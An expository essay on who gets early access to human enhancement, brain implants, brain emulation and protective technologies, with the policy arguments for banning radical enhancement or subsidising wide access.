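# Who gets enhanced, uploaded or protected first: conflict over access to transformative technologies, and whether unequal power can be avoided

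## What the technologies are and what it means to go first

Disputes over access to transformative technologies concern who should get them first, who should pay, and who should decide how people use them. They centre on three kinds of technology. Human enhancement raises people's abilities or lengthens their lives. Whole brain emulation, also called uploading, would scan a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Protective technologies guard their users against dangers that other people still face. Examples include vaccines against a new pandemic and software that repairs security flaws before an AI-assisted attacker finds them. Each technology would be scarce at first, and a head start might leave one group stronger than another for a long time. Much of the debate is about things nobody has built, so some claims rest on data, some on models, and some only on analogies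 with older technologies.

Ethicists use "enhancement" more narrowly than ordinary speakers, who use it for any improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised 2025) reserves the word for biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. On that definition, whether a technology counts as an enhancement depends on who uses it. Surgery that strengthens an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage. Developers of even very strange enhancements can therefore nearly always point to some medical use that justifies research and sale, and the first users will usually be patients. Radical enhancement means raising a person's abilities or lifespan far beyond anything humans have had, which no product on the market comes close to doing.

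### Where the technologies stand in late 2026

Parents can already buy embryo selection. After in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo, and a company turns the results into risk scores and predictions. The American company Nucleus Genomics offers screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, along with predictions of height, body mass index and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. It also advertises its own figure of a 14-point IQ gap between a couple's embryos. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, reports that fertility doctors and geneticists doubt the claim. If the figure is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos, the expected gain over picking one at random is only about seven points, before allowing for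 errors in the score. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, reports that professional organisations call the promise of smarter children premature and reckless, and that scientists disagree among themselves. Selection is also limited to the embryos a couple has already made, so any child it produces is one the same parents could have had by chance.

Gene editing has no such limit, at least in principle. Doctors already use it to treat disease by editing cells that play no part in reproduction. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Casgevy, a sickle cell treatment based on the editing tool CRISPR, in 2023. Editing an embryo is a much bigger step, because the change can reach every cell of the future child, including eggs or sperm, and so pass to descendants. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes several startups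 that want to do it, and a US legal provision that effectively stops anyone from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that one of these startups, Origin Genomics, hopes to prove that the benefits of repairing disease genes outweigh the risks. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited in 2018 and went to prison for three years.

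The best recent evidence on the technique comes from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University. Egli's team used base editing, which cuts one strand of the DNA instead of both, on human embryos that were not meant to be implanted. They found few unwanted small changes and no large deletions, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. But most of the edited embryos were mosaics, with DNA that differed from cell to cell, and embryos stopped developing when the team delivered the editor as RNA instead of protein. Mosaicism is a serious obstacle because a clinic can safely test only a few cells before implantation, and testing may miss a bad edit elsewhere in the embryo. In IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026), the study's first author, Štěpán Jeřábek, said that many safety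 questions need answers before clinical use. These findings concern a couple of well-studied genes. Intelligence depends on many genes and on the environment, and editing for it remains theoretical.

Brain implants have gone further. On 13 March 2026 China's regulator approved NEO, a coin-sized device from the Shanghai company Neuracle. Isaacs-Thomas (2026), in *ICYMI*, describes it as the first brain-computer interface that any country has cleared for commercial use. Its electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain and pick up signals when the patient tries to move a hand. A computer decodes the signals and drives a robotic glove. In the United States, Elon Musk's company Neuralink announced in November 2026 that the FDA would let it begin a pivotal trial, a late stage of testing that can support an application to sell the device. More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's work,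 but Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the implant is still investigational. Both devices are for people with severe paralysis, and neither gives a healthy user an ability outside the human range.

No product exists for radical life extension, and nobody has shown that a treatment can extend human life beyond the longest lifespans on record. In 2025, Max Berry, a biologist and company founder, proposed longevity edits to an audience of embryo-editing enthusiasts, but the genes he discussed were ones that lengthen the lives of mice.

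Uploading is further off still. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Someone who paid for an upload and got a simulation would therefore have only an imitation of themselves. Whether even a perfect emulation would be conscious, or would be the same person, is a separate question that the report leaves aside. The running model is called an upload, or an "em" in the economist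 Robin Hanson's word. It would be one sort of digital mind, a term that covers any mind running on a computer, whether copied from a human or built as AI.

The largest brain map so far is of a male fruit fly, with just over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, about half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain, who helped make the fly map, call modelling it out of reach in *A connectomics milestone* (2026). Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping it, and no method yet records more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, spike by spike, in any species. A startup called Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a fly brain to a virtual body, and it plans a mouse emulation within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. It is doubtful that the fly model meets the stricter definition,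 since current brain models still largely omit the chemical signals that adjust how neurons respond. Mapping at this resolution means fixing a dead brain in chemicals and slicing it up, so with present methods the first person to be uploaded would have to have died.

Protection is the most familiar of the three goods. Vaccines and protective equipment for known diseases are ordinary products, but nobody can stockpile a vaccine against a pathogen that has not appeared yet, so scarcity returns with each new outbreak. The best defence against AI-assisted attacks may be an AI model, which its developer can release to some organisations before others. Protection also overlaps with enhancement, because a vaccine can strengthen the body's defences beyond their normal level, though hardly anybody objects to it as an enhancement.

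### Three ways of being first

"Going first" can mean being the test subject, being the first paying customer, or controlling the technology. The history of NEO shows why these meanings should be kept separate, though people often confuse them.

In late 2024 surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai implanted the device in a 38-year-old man named Dong, who had a spinal cord injury. He was the first trial patient in the city and one of only three in the country, so he accepted the risk of a device that almost nobody had tried. A month later he could hold a cup and drink from it, according to the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *Brain-computer interface technology helps paralyzed man recover* (2024). The first commercial implant came on 13 July 2026, when the same hospital operated on a patient who had been in a car accident ten years earlier. Fudan University's *World’s First*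 (2026) records the operation as the first prescribed since the device's approval, and Yicai Global's *Shanghai Hospital Performs World’s First Commercial BCI Implant Surgery Using Homegrown Device* confirms that the implant was NEO. This patient benefited from what doctors had learned in the trials.

Neither patient controls the technology. Neuracle makes the device, and the regulator decides who may have it. MERICS's *China's swift moves on brain-computer interfaces challenge Europe and the US* describes how the Chinese government has published a roadmap for building world-class implant companies by 2030 and set up a brain-science fund of 11.6 billion yuan. The government is also trying to write the field's vocabulary and data formats into international standards. The officials involved don't need implants themselves. Control also looks like the most durable kind of lead, since a test subject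 can easily fall behind and be left with the oldest model in the field.

With embryo editing, the parents would be the customers, and their child would be the test subject without having agreed to it. Others would control the technology. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, for example, licenses two of the newer editing methods, and its licences prohibit any use to modify the human germline, the cells that pass DNA to descendants.

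The access lag is the time between a technology's first use and the moment a given group can get it. About twenty months passed between Dong's operation and the first NEO prescription. Americans still cannot get a Neuralink implant outside a trial.

Three disputes arise during that time. The dispute over priority is about who comes first when there is not enough for everyone. NEO is open to people aged 18 to 60 with partial paralysis from a neck injury who can still move their upper arms, a rule that excludes some patients who are worse off. The dispute over cost is about whether the user, an insurer or the taxpayer should pay. Sixth Tone's *China Performs First Brain Implant Procedure Under State Pricing* (2025) describes a patient surnamed Liu, the first whose implant a hospital billed under China's national price scheme, though Liu did not have to pay the surgical fee. The dispute over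 control is about who may permit, refuse or set conditions. In the United States, a rider that Congress attaches to spending bills each year bars the FDA from considering trials with edited embryos. Settling one dispute need not settle another, since a government could give everyone free implants and still keep the power to switch them off.

### Gaps in welfare, ability and power

Unequal access can open three different gaps. In a welfare gap, one group's lives go better. In an ability gap, one group can do things the other can't, or can do them much better. A power gap, or power asymmetry, is a lasting difference in the ability of two groups to get their way against each other's resistance. A pill that abolished back pain for the rich would open a welfare gap but hardly affect power. Philosophers have imagined a purer case, the super-beneficiary, which gets far more well-being than a human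 does from the same resources but might be quite helpless. A post-person, a hypothetical being with higher moral status than a person, differs from humans in how much its interests count, which is separate from all three gaps.

A gap in ability need not become a gap in power, because power also depends on numbers, organisation, property, weapons and law. For example, The Hastings Center's *Enhancing Humans* recounts that 23 of the 25 swimmers who broke world records at the 2008 Olympics wore the LZR Racer, a full-body suit that added buoyancy and cut drag. The suit made its wearers faster but gave them no say over the rules, and swimming's governing body then banned it. This is only an analogy, and it favours the claim, because the rule-makers were never weaker than the swimmers and the suits were easy to see.

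Enhanced ability could still turn into power, but no data exist on enhanced populations, so the argument for this is a chain of reasoning in which any step could be wrong. It begins with competition for positional goods, whose value to their owner depends on others having less of them, such as a place at a top university or the winning bid for a contract. Enhanced people would win more of these, and others would feel pushed to follow. The Hastings Center paper warns that in business, sport and politics, abstaining may not be a realistic option for some. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, likewise told Undark that he expects many parents to edit reluctantly.

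The winners can then spend their gains on the next round of enhancement, for themselves or their children. If they do so faster than everyone else gains access, the gap widens. In time, employers and institutions may reorganise around what enhanced people can do. Some people may then be unable to join what the philosopher Allen Buchanan calls the dominant cooperative scheme, the main set of jobs, institutions and rules through which a society's members work together. This exclusion is probably the most important step in the process, because people whose work is not needed cannot bargain by withholding it.

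Law is their only remaining protection, and it depends on who runs the courts, the legislature and the police. If the enhanced come to run those too, they can expropriate the others, taking their property by force or by changing the law. They may have promised never to do this, but a bargain fails when both sides know that one will later be strong enough to break its promise. Political scientists and economists call this a commitment problem.

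The chain could be much shorter for digital minds. A small enhanced minority would still be outnumbered, but emulations could be copied or run faster, as 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* notes. They also would not age, so the values they held when they gained influence might last a very long time. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a superintelligence, a mind or group of minds far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

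Writers take four positions on what to do about this. Some would forbid radical enhancement. Others would allow it and spend public money to widen access. A third group would start early, while the technologies are still weak, under institutions that those who go first share with everyone else. A fourth group expects a lasting imbalance of power regardless of the law, and looks for ways to make it safe for the weaker side.

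## The case for forbidding radical enhancement

Most people who would forbid radical enhancement want to protect equality. They fear that a far more capable minority would stop treating everyone else as equals, and they want laws in place before such a minority exists. Some would ban any heritable genetic change, even the repair of a disease gene. Others would allow substantial improvements, as long as nobody ends up far outside the human range.

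### Human nature, a treaty and a limit

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the best-known case for forbidding radical enhancement in his book *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) condensed it for a Foreign Policy issue on the world's most dangerous ideas, choosing the movement that wants to use technology to free people from their biological limits. He starts from the history of who counted as fully human. When Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal, the phrase left out women and Black people. Advanced societies only slowly came to accept that being human is enough to entitle somebody to political and legal equality. Fukuyama thinks this belief depends on another one, that all people share a human essence which matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or even intelligence. He argues that enhancement would alter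 that essence. If some people became superior, it is unclear what rights they would claim, and what rights the people left behind would still have.

He also doubts that anyone can improve human nature one trait at a time, because changing one trait alters others in ways nobody can predict. Without aggression, he argues, people could not defend themselves, and without jealousy they would never feel love. *All Too Human*, a critical review in *In These Times*, notes that he worries more about subtle political and social harm than about the frightening uses of biotechnology. He thinks people will foresee and prevent the frightening uses, so much of the danger lies in small steps that each look reasonable.

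The argument's weak point is that Fukuyama's essay never says what the human essence consists of, so it is hard to tell which changes would damage it. Allen Buchanan, quoted with approval in *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021), points out that people already judge some parts of human nature to be good and others bad. They must therefore have some standard of goodness besides human nature, and by that standard some changes could be improvements.

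A similar fear led three health lawyers, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), to draft a treaty in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Countries that joined would have to act, with criminal laws if necessary, to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or with an embryo, egg or sperm carrying a deliberate heritable change. They would also have to regulate fertility clinics and embryo laboratories, and they could not opt out of individual clauses.

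Annas and colleagues put the burden of proof on people who want to pursue radical enhancement. They argue that no scientist or company has the right to redesign the species, and that only a body representing everyone on the planet could make that decision. They predict that an enhanced species would regard ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary humans might attack first. They dismiss equal access as a solution, because in 2002 fewer than a tenth of the world's people had access to contemporary medical care, and more than 40 million Americans had no health insurance.

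The treaty addresses this fear poorly. It would forbid repairing a sickle cell gene in an embryo, which makes nobody superior, but it would not cover drugs, brain implants or uploads.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable enhancement by the result rather than the technique. He defended parents' freedom to enhance their children in a 2004 book, but warned in *Humanity's End* (2010) that radical enhancement of some humans could lead to tyranny over the others. He still accepts moderate enhancement, which he defines, in a passage Blackford quotes, by levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings". Radical enhancement goes far past those levels. His benchmarks are the intellect of Albert Einstein, the speed of Usain Bolt and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Blackford adds a borderline case, a drug that lets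 somebody run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds, and a clear one, a person who runs like a cheetah.

Agar has two main reasons for stopping there. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, explains that Agar values human relationships, art and morality from the standpoint of the human species, and sees no evidence that posthumans would share any of them. Agar also thinks the gap in ability between humans and posthumans could be as wide as the one between chimpanzees and humans, too wide for the two groups to deal with each other on equal terms. For example, people with very long lives ahead of them would have a strong motive to test risky medical treatments on people with short ones. Relatedly, Agar worries that post-persons might claim their higher moral status entitled them to do so.

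### From early access to oppression

The part of the case that concerns power rests on four premises:

1. Early access to enhancement follows wealth.
2. The advantage passes to children or compounds in some other way.
3. The enhanced and the unenhanced stop seeing each other as equals.
4. The stronger group oppresses the weaker one, or the two groups fight.

All four are empirical claims about the future. The conclusion also needs a value judgement, that avoiding this outcome is worth the benefits people would give up. People can easily overrate a chain of claims like this. If each step had a 70 percent chance given the earlier ones, the whole chain would have a chance of only about 24 percent. Supporters of a ban can reply that a 24 percent chance of slavery or genocide is far too high, so the case for a ban depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof.

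The claim about wealth has the best evidence. *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (Qiu, 2026) describes a girl in Shanghai with a mild developmental disorder, whose parents paid a research team $860,000 to design a gene-editing treatment for her. She died within days of the injection in March 2025. Although this was treatment rather than enhancement, it shows that money can buy early access to a technology, and that this can be the most dangerous time to use it. Wealth therefore better predicts who will get a technology once it works than who will try it first.

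In 2016 the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 4,700 US adults about gene editing for babies, brain chips and synthetic blood. Hsu, in *Americans Fear Enhanced Humans Will Worsen Inequality*, reports that many feared these technologies would widen the gap between haves and have-nots, and that attitudes on this point were similar across income and education levels. One focus-group member said that people with the enhancements "could probably get away with anything". Respondents were less hostile to gene editing that would cut a baby's risk of disease, which 36 percent expected to do society more good than harm and 28 percent expected to do more harm than good. The survey is ten years old, covers one country, and measures only what people expect to happen.

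Whether the advantage would last depends partly on whom enhanced people have children with. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, considers the extreme case in which they become a separate species. Any two people differ at about 3 million DNA letters. A modern human and a Neanderthal differ at about three times as many, yet the two groups had children together, and populations outside Africa still carry some Neanderthal DNA. Kornienko uses a lower threshold for a new species, 6 million letters, and thinks enhancement is very unlikely to reach it. A separate species would also need reproductive isolation, which only a regime that strictly controlled reproduction could impose.

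This is strong evidence against the treaty's picture of a new species, but the argument about power depends only on a lasting advantage. Ordinary inheritance would dilute the advantage. If the effects of the edited genes add up, the child of an enhanced and an unenhanced parent gets about half of it, and a grandchild with another unenhanced parent gets about a quarter. But rich people often marry each other, and a family that kept its money could restore the advantage by paying for new edits in every generation.

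There are no data on how enhanced people would regard everyone else, so both sides argue from history and analogy. Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, replied to Annas and colleagues there around 2009 in *Transhumanism and the Limits of Democracy*. He argues that political equality has never rested on biology, since slavery and aristocracy were common when everybody was unenhanced, and that people's ideals are what changed over the past two centuries. This is a good answer to Fukuyama up to a point, because it shows that a shared nature does not guarantee equal rights, but it does not show that equal rights would survive without one. Women and Black people won their rights partly by disproving claims that they were inferior, which the unenhanced might not be able to do.

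At the last step, the weaker group could lose nearly everything without anyone setting out to harm it. The closest biological precedent, the disappearance of the Neanderthals around 40,000 years ago, suggests this is possible, though the analogy is loose. Kornienko notes that researchers have found no substantial evidence of mass killing by *Homo sapiens*. They point instead to climate change, competition for resources and interbreeding.

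### Liberty and levelling down

Bailey also argues that a ban would be illiberal even if most voters wanted one. He relies on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will always disagree about the deepest questions of how to live, so it is wrong for some of them to use the state to suppress the reasonable worldviews of others. Bailey thinks transhumanism is one of those worldviews. To show what unrestrained majorities do, he points out that American states had forcibly sterilised some 66,000 people by the 1960s, and that 38 states outlawed marriage between Black and white people in the 1920s. He would limit regulators to judging whether a treatment is safe and effective and protecting people from force and fraud.

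Whether a ban on radical enhancement imposes one view of a good life on people who reject it depends on the reason for the ban. A ban that rests on Fukuyama's human essence, or on Agar's attachment to human ways of living, does seem to. A ban meant to prevent slavery doesn't, because a liberal state may restrict conduct that endangers others. To answer that case for a ban, Bailey has to show that the danger is unreal. He expects the first enhancements to be pills and shots that nearly everybody could have. He says gene editing would later give children advantages that other children already get naturally, which would narrow the gap. But radical enhancement by definition gives people abilities that nobody has naturally, so his argument works only for moderate enhancement, which Agar would allow anyway.

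Another objection is that a ban makes some people worse off and nobody better off, which philosophers call levelling down. Stopping a rich woman from living to 150 does not lengthen any poor woman's life. The objection is sound where the gap is only in welfare. It is much weaker for positional goods and for power, where one side's gain is the other side's loss. For example, an arms limit makes a country safer even if that country could never have afforded the weapons.

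Prohibition would still do harm, and the harm depends on what is banned. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that a growning number of patients have had gene-editing treatments for severe inherited diseases but can still pass the mutations on to their children. The treaty would rule out editing to prevent this. Agar's limit would allow it but would rule out radical life extension, which could deny decades of life to everyone who would eventually have had access. Robin Hanson argues that delaying uploads would even make inequality worse.

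### How prohibition has worked

People can also get around a national ban by going abroad. In 2002 Michelle and Jayson Whitaker asked Britain's fertility regulator for permission to select an embryo that would be a tissue match for their son Charlie, who had a rare anaemia. The regulator refused on ethical grounds, so they went to the United States, where selection was legal. Their son James was born in June 2003, and doctors used stem cells from his umbilical cord to treat Charlie. Bailey reports that both boys were healthy six years later. He uses the story to warn against moralising regulators, but it should also worry egalitarians. A national ban leaves a technology open to anyone who can afford to travel, so it may tie early access even more closely to wealth.

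Annas and colleagues wanted a treaty because they saw this problem. They also cite the biotechnology advocate Gregory Stock, who replied that no treaty could hold because every country would have an economic incentive to defect and capture the market.

The treaty that France and Germany proposed to ban human cloning was an early test. On 6 November 2003, after two years of debate, a United Nations committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). McCook's *UN bans reproductive cloning* reports that the committee later backed a non-binding text, which one diplomat described as intentionally ambiguous. Annas and colleagues had hoped that cloning would be a good place to start, because governments around the world had condemned the cloning of babies. Many more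 people might want enhancement, so a treaty against it would probably be harder to get.

Europe has come closest to a binding international rule. *Heritable human genome editing*, an article on the human rights debate, cites Article 13 of the 1997 Oviedo Convention, which limits interventions in the human genome but binds only the countries that ratify the convention.

A ban that some people evaded could still do some good. A few enhanced children born abroad could not dominate anybody, and while their numbers stayed small, schools and employers would have little reason to reorganise around them. However, those few would probably come from the richest and best-connected families.

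Laws can also fail at home, when their wording doesn't cover a new technique. British lawmakers thought their 1990 fertility law covered cloning, but in November 2001 the High Court ruled that it didn't, because the law defined an embryo as a product of fertilisation. Parliament closed the gap within about two weeks, and a higher court later reversed the ruling. Lawmakers can evidently act quickly when a gap is obvious and very few people want to keep it open.

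Heritable gene editing has been a harder test of prohibition. Chinese guidelines already ruled out what He Jiankui did in 2018, but a court jailed him only after the twins were born, when the edits could not be reversed. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, but its oversight of related work is still poor. Qiu recounts that an investigation published in Science in July 2026 found that the hospital had approved the Shanghai girl's treatment before it had toxicology results, which showed liver and kidney damage in monkeys. A separate Shanghai government investigation later corroborated the lapses. The consent form did not mention a risk of death, and the researchers later published their preclinical findings without disclosing that she had died. A ban on heritable editing would not cover this kind of treatment, but a regulator that learns of a death so late could easily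 miss an illegal pregnancy.

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and other groups in the field called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, but companies have not stayed away. Origin Genomics, a New York startup, hopes to show that embryo editing is worth the risk, and its founder and chief executive, Cathy Tie, is testing the technology on cells, according to Stein. After scientists reported edits to single-cell human embryos in June 2026, some of their colleagues feared that the work would "open the floodgates" (Tangermann 2026).

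Kornienko wrote in March 2025 that heritable editing was banned worldwide, but the bans vary widely in strength. Germany, Norway and France had laws against it by 2002. In 2026 the United States still relied on a yearly spending rider that binds the FDA. The rider does not stop a company from using private money to develop the technique on embryos, short of starting a pregnancy. If Congress let the rider lapse, the FDA could consider an application, but would still have to judge whether the procedure was safe.

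Safety concerns have probably done as much as law to hold back embryo editing so far. Kornienko judged the standard CRISPR method too unreliable for any regulator to approve in embryos, even if no one had ethical objections. The bans have therefore mostly prevented something that few responsible doctors wanted to do. Pressure to lift them will be much greater if a company can show that editing is safe.

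## The case for allowing enhancement and paying for wide access

A government that expects enhancement to become safe can plan to spread it instead of banning it. Allen Buchanan has defended this approach in the most detail, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes hold versions of it. Hughes, who calls his position democratic transhumanism, wants governments to make enhancements safe and available to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the optimists who would recognise the political and moral rights of cyborgs and posthumans. Supporters of this approach can accept that the rich would probably be enhanced first, and that a lasting gap would be dangerous. But when only rich families can afford school, people usually propose building free schools rather than closing existing ones.

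### Benefits to other people

Enhancing one person can also benefit others. Buchanan (2008) makes this point in *Enhancement and the Ethics of Development* against opponents of enhancement, who often weigh risks to all of society against benefits to the enhanced person alone. A scientist with an improved memory who finds a new antibiotic may make money from it, but most of the benefit goes to patients. Some enhancements may also have network effects, becoming more valuable as more people have them. Literacy is a clear precedent, since writing is of little use to someone whose neighbours can't read.

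These effects are a reason to subsidize enhancement, apart from equality. People buy a treatment mostly for what it will do for them and their families, so too few would buy one that also helped strangers. The argument relies on analogy with older technologies, because nobody has measured what enhanced people would contribute to everyone else. In *Enhancement and Equality*, the philosopher Greg Bognar (2012) accepts that network effects are possible but warns that harmful competition could outweigh them. Nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger.

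Defenders of enhancement also argue that the present distribution of ability is unfair. Nobody earns the genes they are born with, yet those genes affect income and status. The Stanford Encyclopedia applies this argument to sport, where less talented athletes can lose economic opportunities as well as races. An enhancement could narrow such gaps if it gave the most help to people who start with the least ability. *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (Buchanan, Cole and Keohane, 2009) cites work by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg on drugs that improve thinking most in people of lower ability, and compares these drugs to cheap calculators, which help people who are bad at mathematics to keep up.

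The argument from natural talent starts from a true premise, but it doesn't support an unregulated market. At present a poor couple can have a brilliant child by luck. If parents had to pay for brilliance, rich couples would have a better chance of having a brilliant child. The argument therefore best supports subsidies, or enhancements that help the worst off most.

Another common defence of enhancement is that parents already buy advantages for their children with private schools and extra lessons. Bognar agrees that it is morally arbitrary to treat genetic methods differently from environmental ones. But he thinks a society may restrict any method, genetic or environmental, that greatly increases inequality without enough benefit.

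Buchanan, Cole and Keohane add that it is hard to predict whether an innovation will make a society more or less just, so early bans would sometimes block innovations that would have helped the poor.

### Exclusion without hostility

Buchanan's idea of the dominant cooperative scheme gives a stronger reason to care about access than ordinary unfairness does. The idea comes from *From Chance to Choice* (2000), which he wrote with Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler, and Arneson's *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?* (2002) explains and criticises it. People need certain abilities to take a full part in their society's main institutions. In a modern economy, they generally have to read, keep to a timetable and follow written rules. Whether somebody is disabled depends on how their traits match those requirements, as Wikler had pointed out in 1979. Severe dyslexia,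 for example, would hardly have mattered in a village where nobody read.

Enhancement could raise the level of ability people need to work and take part in politics. Suppose a drug lets people absorb a long technical document in a minute. At first only a few workers take it, and they do ordinary jobs faster. Once most of the staff take it, managers stop writing summaries, shorten deadlines and run meetings at a pace unenhanced people can't follow. Legislators start publishing bills of ten thousand pages with a day for public comment. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it, and none comes from dislike of unenhanced people, but together they leave some people unable to hold a good job or follow a political debate. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane call people in this position "the newly disabled".

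A subsidy would reduce the number of people excluded but could make their exclusion more complete, because managers in the example change how they work only once most of their staff take the drug.

A society that considers this exclusion unjust can give the excluded people the drug or change the scheme to accommodate them. American disability law takes the second approach, requiring "reasonable accommodation" such as wheelchair ramps into courthouses. For unenhanced people, accommodation might mean plain summaries of bills, slower meetings, and jobs designed for them.

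Accommodation can reduce output, and *From Chance to Choice* recognises a competing "maximizing interest", which is each person's legitimate interest in joining the most productive scheme in which they can take part effectively. The book tentatively suggests first bringing as many people as possible up to a good enough level of participation, then giving productivity more weight.

Arneson rejects the threshold because some people would remain below it even after enormous spending, while the same money might greatly help people just above it. He prefers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the larger it is and the worse off its recipient is. He also thinks societies rarely choose a whole scheme at once, so they should judge forms of inclusion one at a time. For example, a government might tax and regulate firms to create paid work for people with severe intellectual disabilities.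 Arneson admits he doesn't know exactly how much extra weight the badly off should get.

His approach is a sensible way to divide a health budget, but it measures everything by well-being. People shut out of work and politics also lose bargaining power, so they could be comfortable on generous benefits and still be insecure.

### When everyone buys and everyone loses

Whether wide access is worth paying for depends on what an enhancement does once everybody has it. Suppose Anna and Ben compete for the same kind of work, and a treatment costs 10 units. It makes its user 5 units more productive. If only one of them buys it, the buyer also gains 15 units at the other's expense. The table compares Anna's result with what she would have if neither bought, first for this treatment and then for a better one that adds 12 units of productivity. The numbers are invented.

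| | Treatment adds 5 | Treatment adds 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anna buys | +10 | +17 |
| Both buy | −5 | +2 |
| Only Ben buys | −15 | −15 |

With the weaker treatment, buying leaves Anna 10 units better off whatever Ben does. If he doesn't buy, she gets +10 instead of 0, and if he does, she gets −5 instead of −15. Ben reasons the same way, so both buy. Their advantages cancel out, and each has paid 10 units for a gain of 5. Both would also buy the better treatment, but each would end up 2 units better off than if neither had bought it.

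Providing the weaker treatment for free would be a mistake. If the state paid the 10 units and recovered them through taxes, people would still end up 5 units worse off on average. A tax of more than 10 units on each purchase would stop the race, because nobody would gain by buying. Subsidising the better treatment makes sense, mainly for people who can't afford the 10 units themselves.

Bognar's own example of such a race is height. Taller people earn more than average, so parents might pay for a gene therapy that made their children tall. If all parents did this, no child would gain an advantage, and the parents would have paid for nothing. Poor parents would suffer most, since they could least spare the money. Bostrom and Sandberg, among others, reply that intelligence is not a purely positional good, because it also has benefits that do not depend on rank. Bognar answers that such benefits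 are not enough. The weaker treatment described above, for example, has a real benefit but still leaves everyone worse off.

Resistance to disease and a longer life are much less positional than height, meaning their value depends much less on having more of them than other people. But healthy people also compete better for jobs, so Bognar expects even purely medical improvements to widen other inequalities if only some people have them.

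He also describes a case that leads to inequality rather than a race. Two people each decide whether to enhance. If neither does, each gets ½. If only one does, that person gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets ½(1 − c), where c is the harm to society from widespread enhancement, such as fiercer competition or a loss of solidarity.

When c is between 0 and 1, both people enhance and both end up with less than ½, which is the same trap as before. When c is greater than 1, each person wants to enhance only if the other doesn't. In a large population whose members meet in pairs, a fraction 1/c will enhance, which is half when c is 2 and a quarter when c is 4. The mathematics doesn't determine who will enhance, but Bognar expects it to be people who are already rich or powerful, because they can best avoid the harm. If c is negative, widespread use benefits society, and he sees no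 reason to restrict access.

A drug that everyone took could reduce inequality by itself if it helped slow learners most. Bognar's conclusion that no beneficial enhancement can do this, even if everyone uses it, is too strong, because his model assumes that both people in it benefit equally, so the gap between them can't narrow. Bognar himself says that people in the worst health have the most to gain from public provision.

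### Ways to pay for access

Public provision would do the most for people with no money. Bognar suggests that health services could offer predictive genetic tests and, if the technology works, genetic changes that reduce disease or lengthen life. Large public demand might encourage innovation and lower the cost of each treatment. But a service with a limited budget can afford only the most cost-effective treatments. So he would let the rich buy new treatments first, and the public service would add them as prices fell. He compares this to organ transplants, which hospitals perform even though there aren't enough organs for everyone who needs one.

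One risk is that poor people will wait a long time for access. By the early 1800s, members of the English royal family were living 12.5 years longer on average than the general population, and the poor waited decades for the remedies the royals had. Public provision also means that officials decide which traits deserve money, which is uncomfortably close to the eugenics programmes of the twentieth century, even if parents remain free to decline.

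A subsidy that covers part of the price costs the state less and leaves more of the choice to users, but a company with a patent may respond by raising its price. Governments could also end up paying for enhancements that give nobody an advantage because everyone has them. At the Sydney Olympics in 2000, the International Olympic Committee gave all teams access to the new FastSkin swimming suits, which was fair to poorer teams. But if the suits helped every swimmer equally, the same people would have won medals if nobody had worn one.

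When a patent keeps the price high, a government can use compulsory licensing, which lets other firms make the product without the owner's permission. World Trade Organization rules allow this, and the Doha Declaration of 2001 confirmed that governments may decide their own reasons for it. Governments must consider each product separately, pay the owner adequate compensation and allow an appeal. Except in emergencies, they must first try to negotiate with the owner. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane put the conventional royalty at 2 to 5 percent.

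Licensing costs taxpayers little, but lower profits may discourage new products, and poor countries that use it risk retaliation from the rich countries where most patent owners are based. It also helps only where the patent makes the product expensive, so it could cut the price of a pill but wouldn't provide the surgeons needed for a brain implant.

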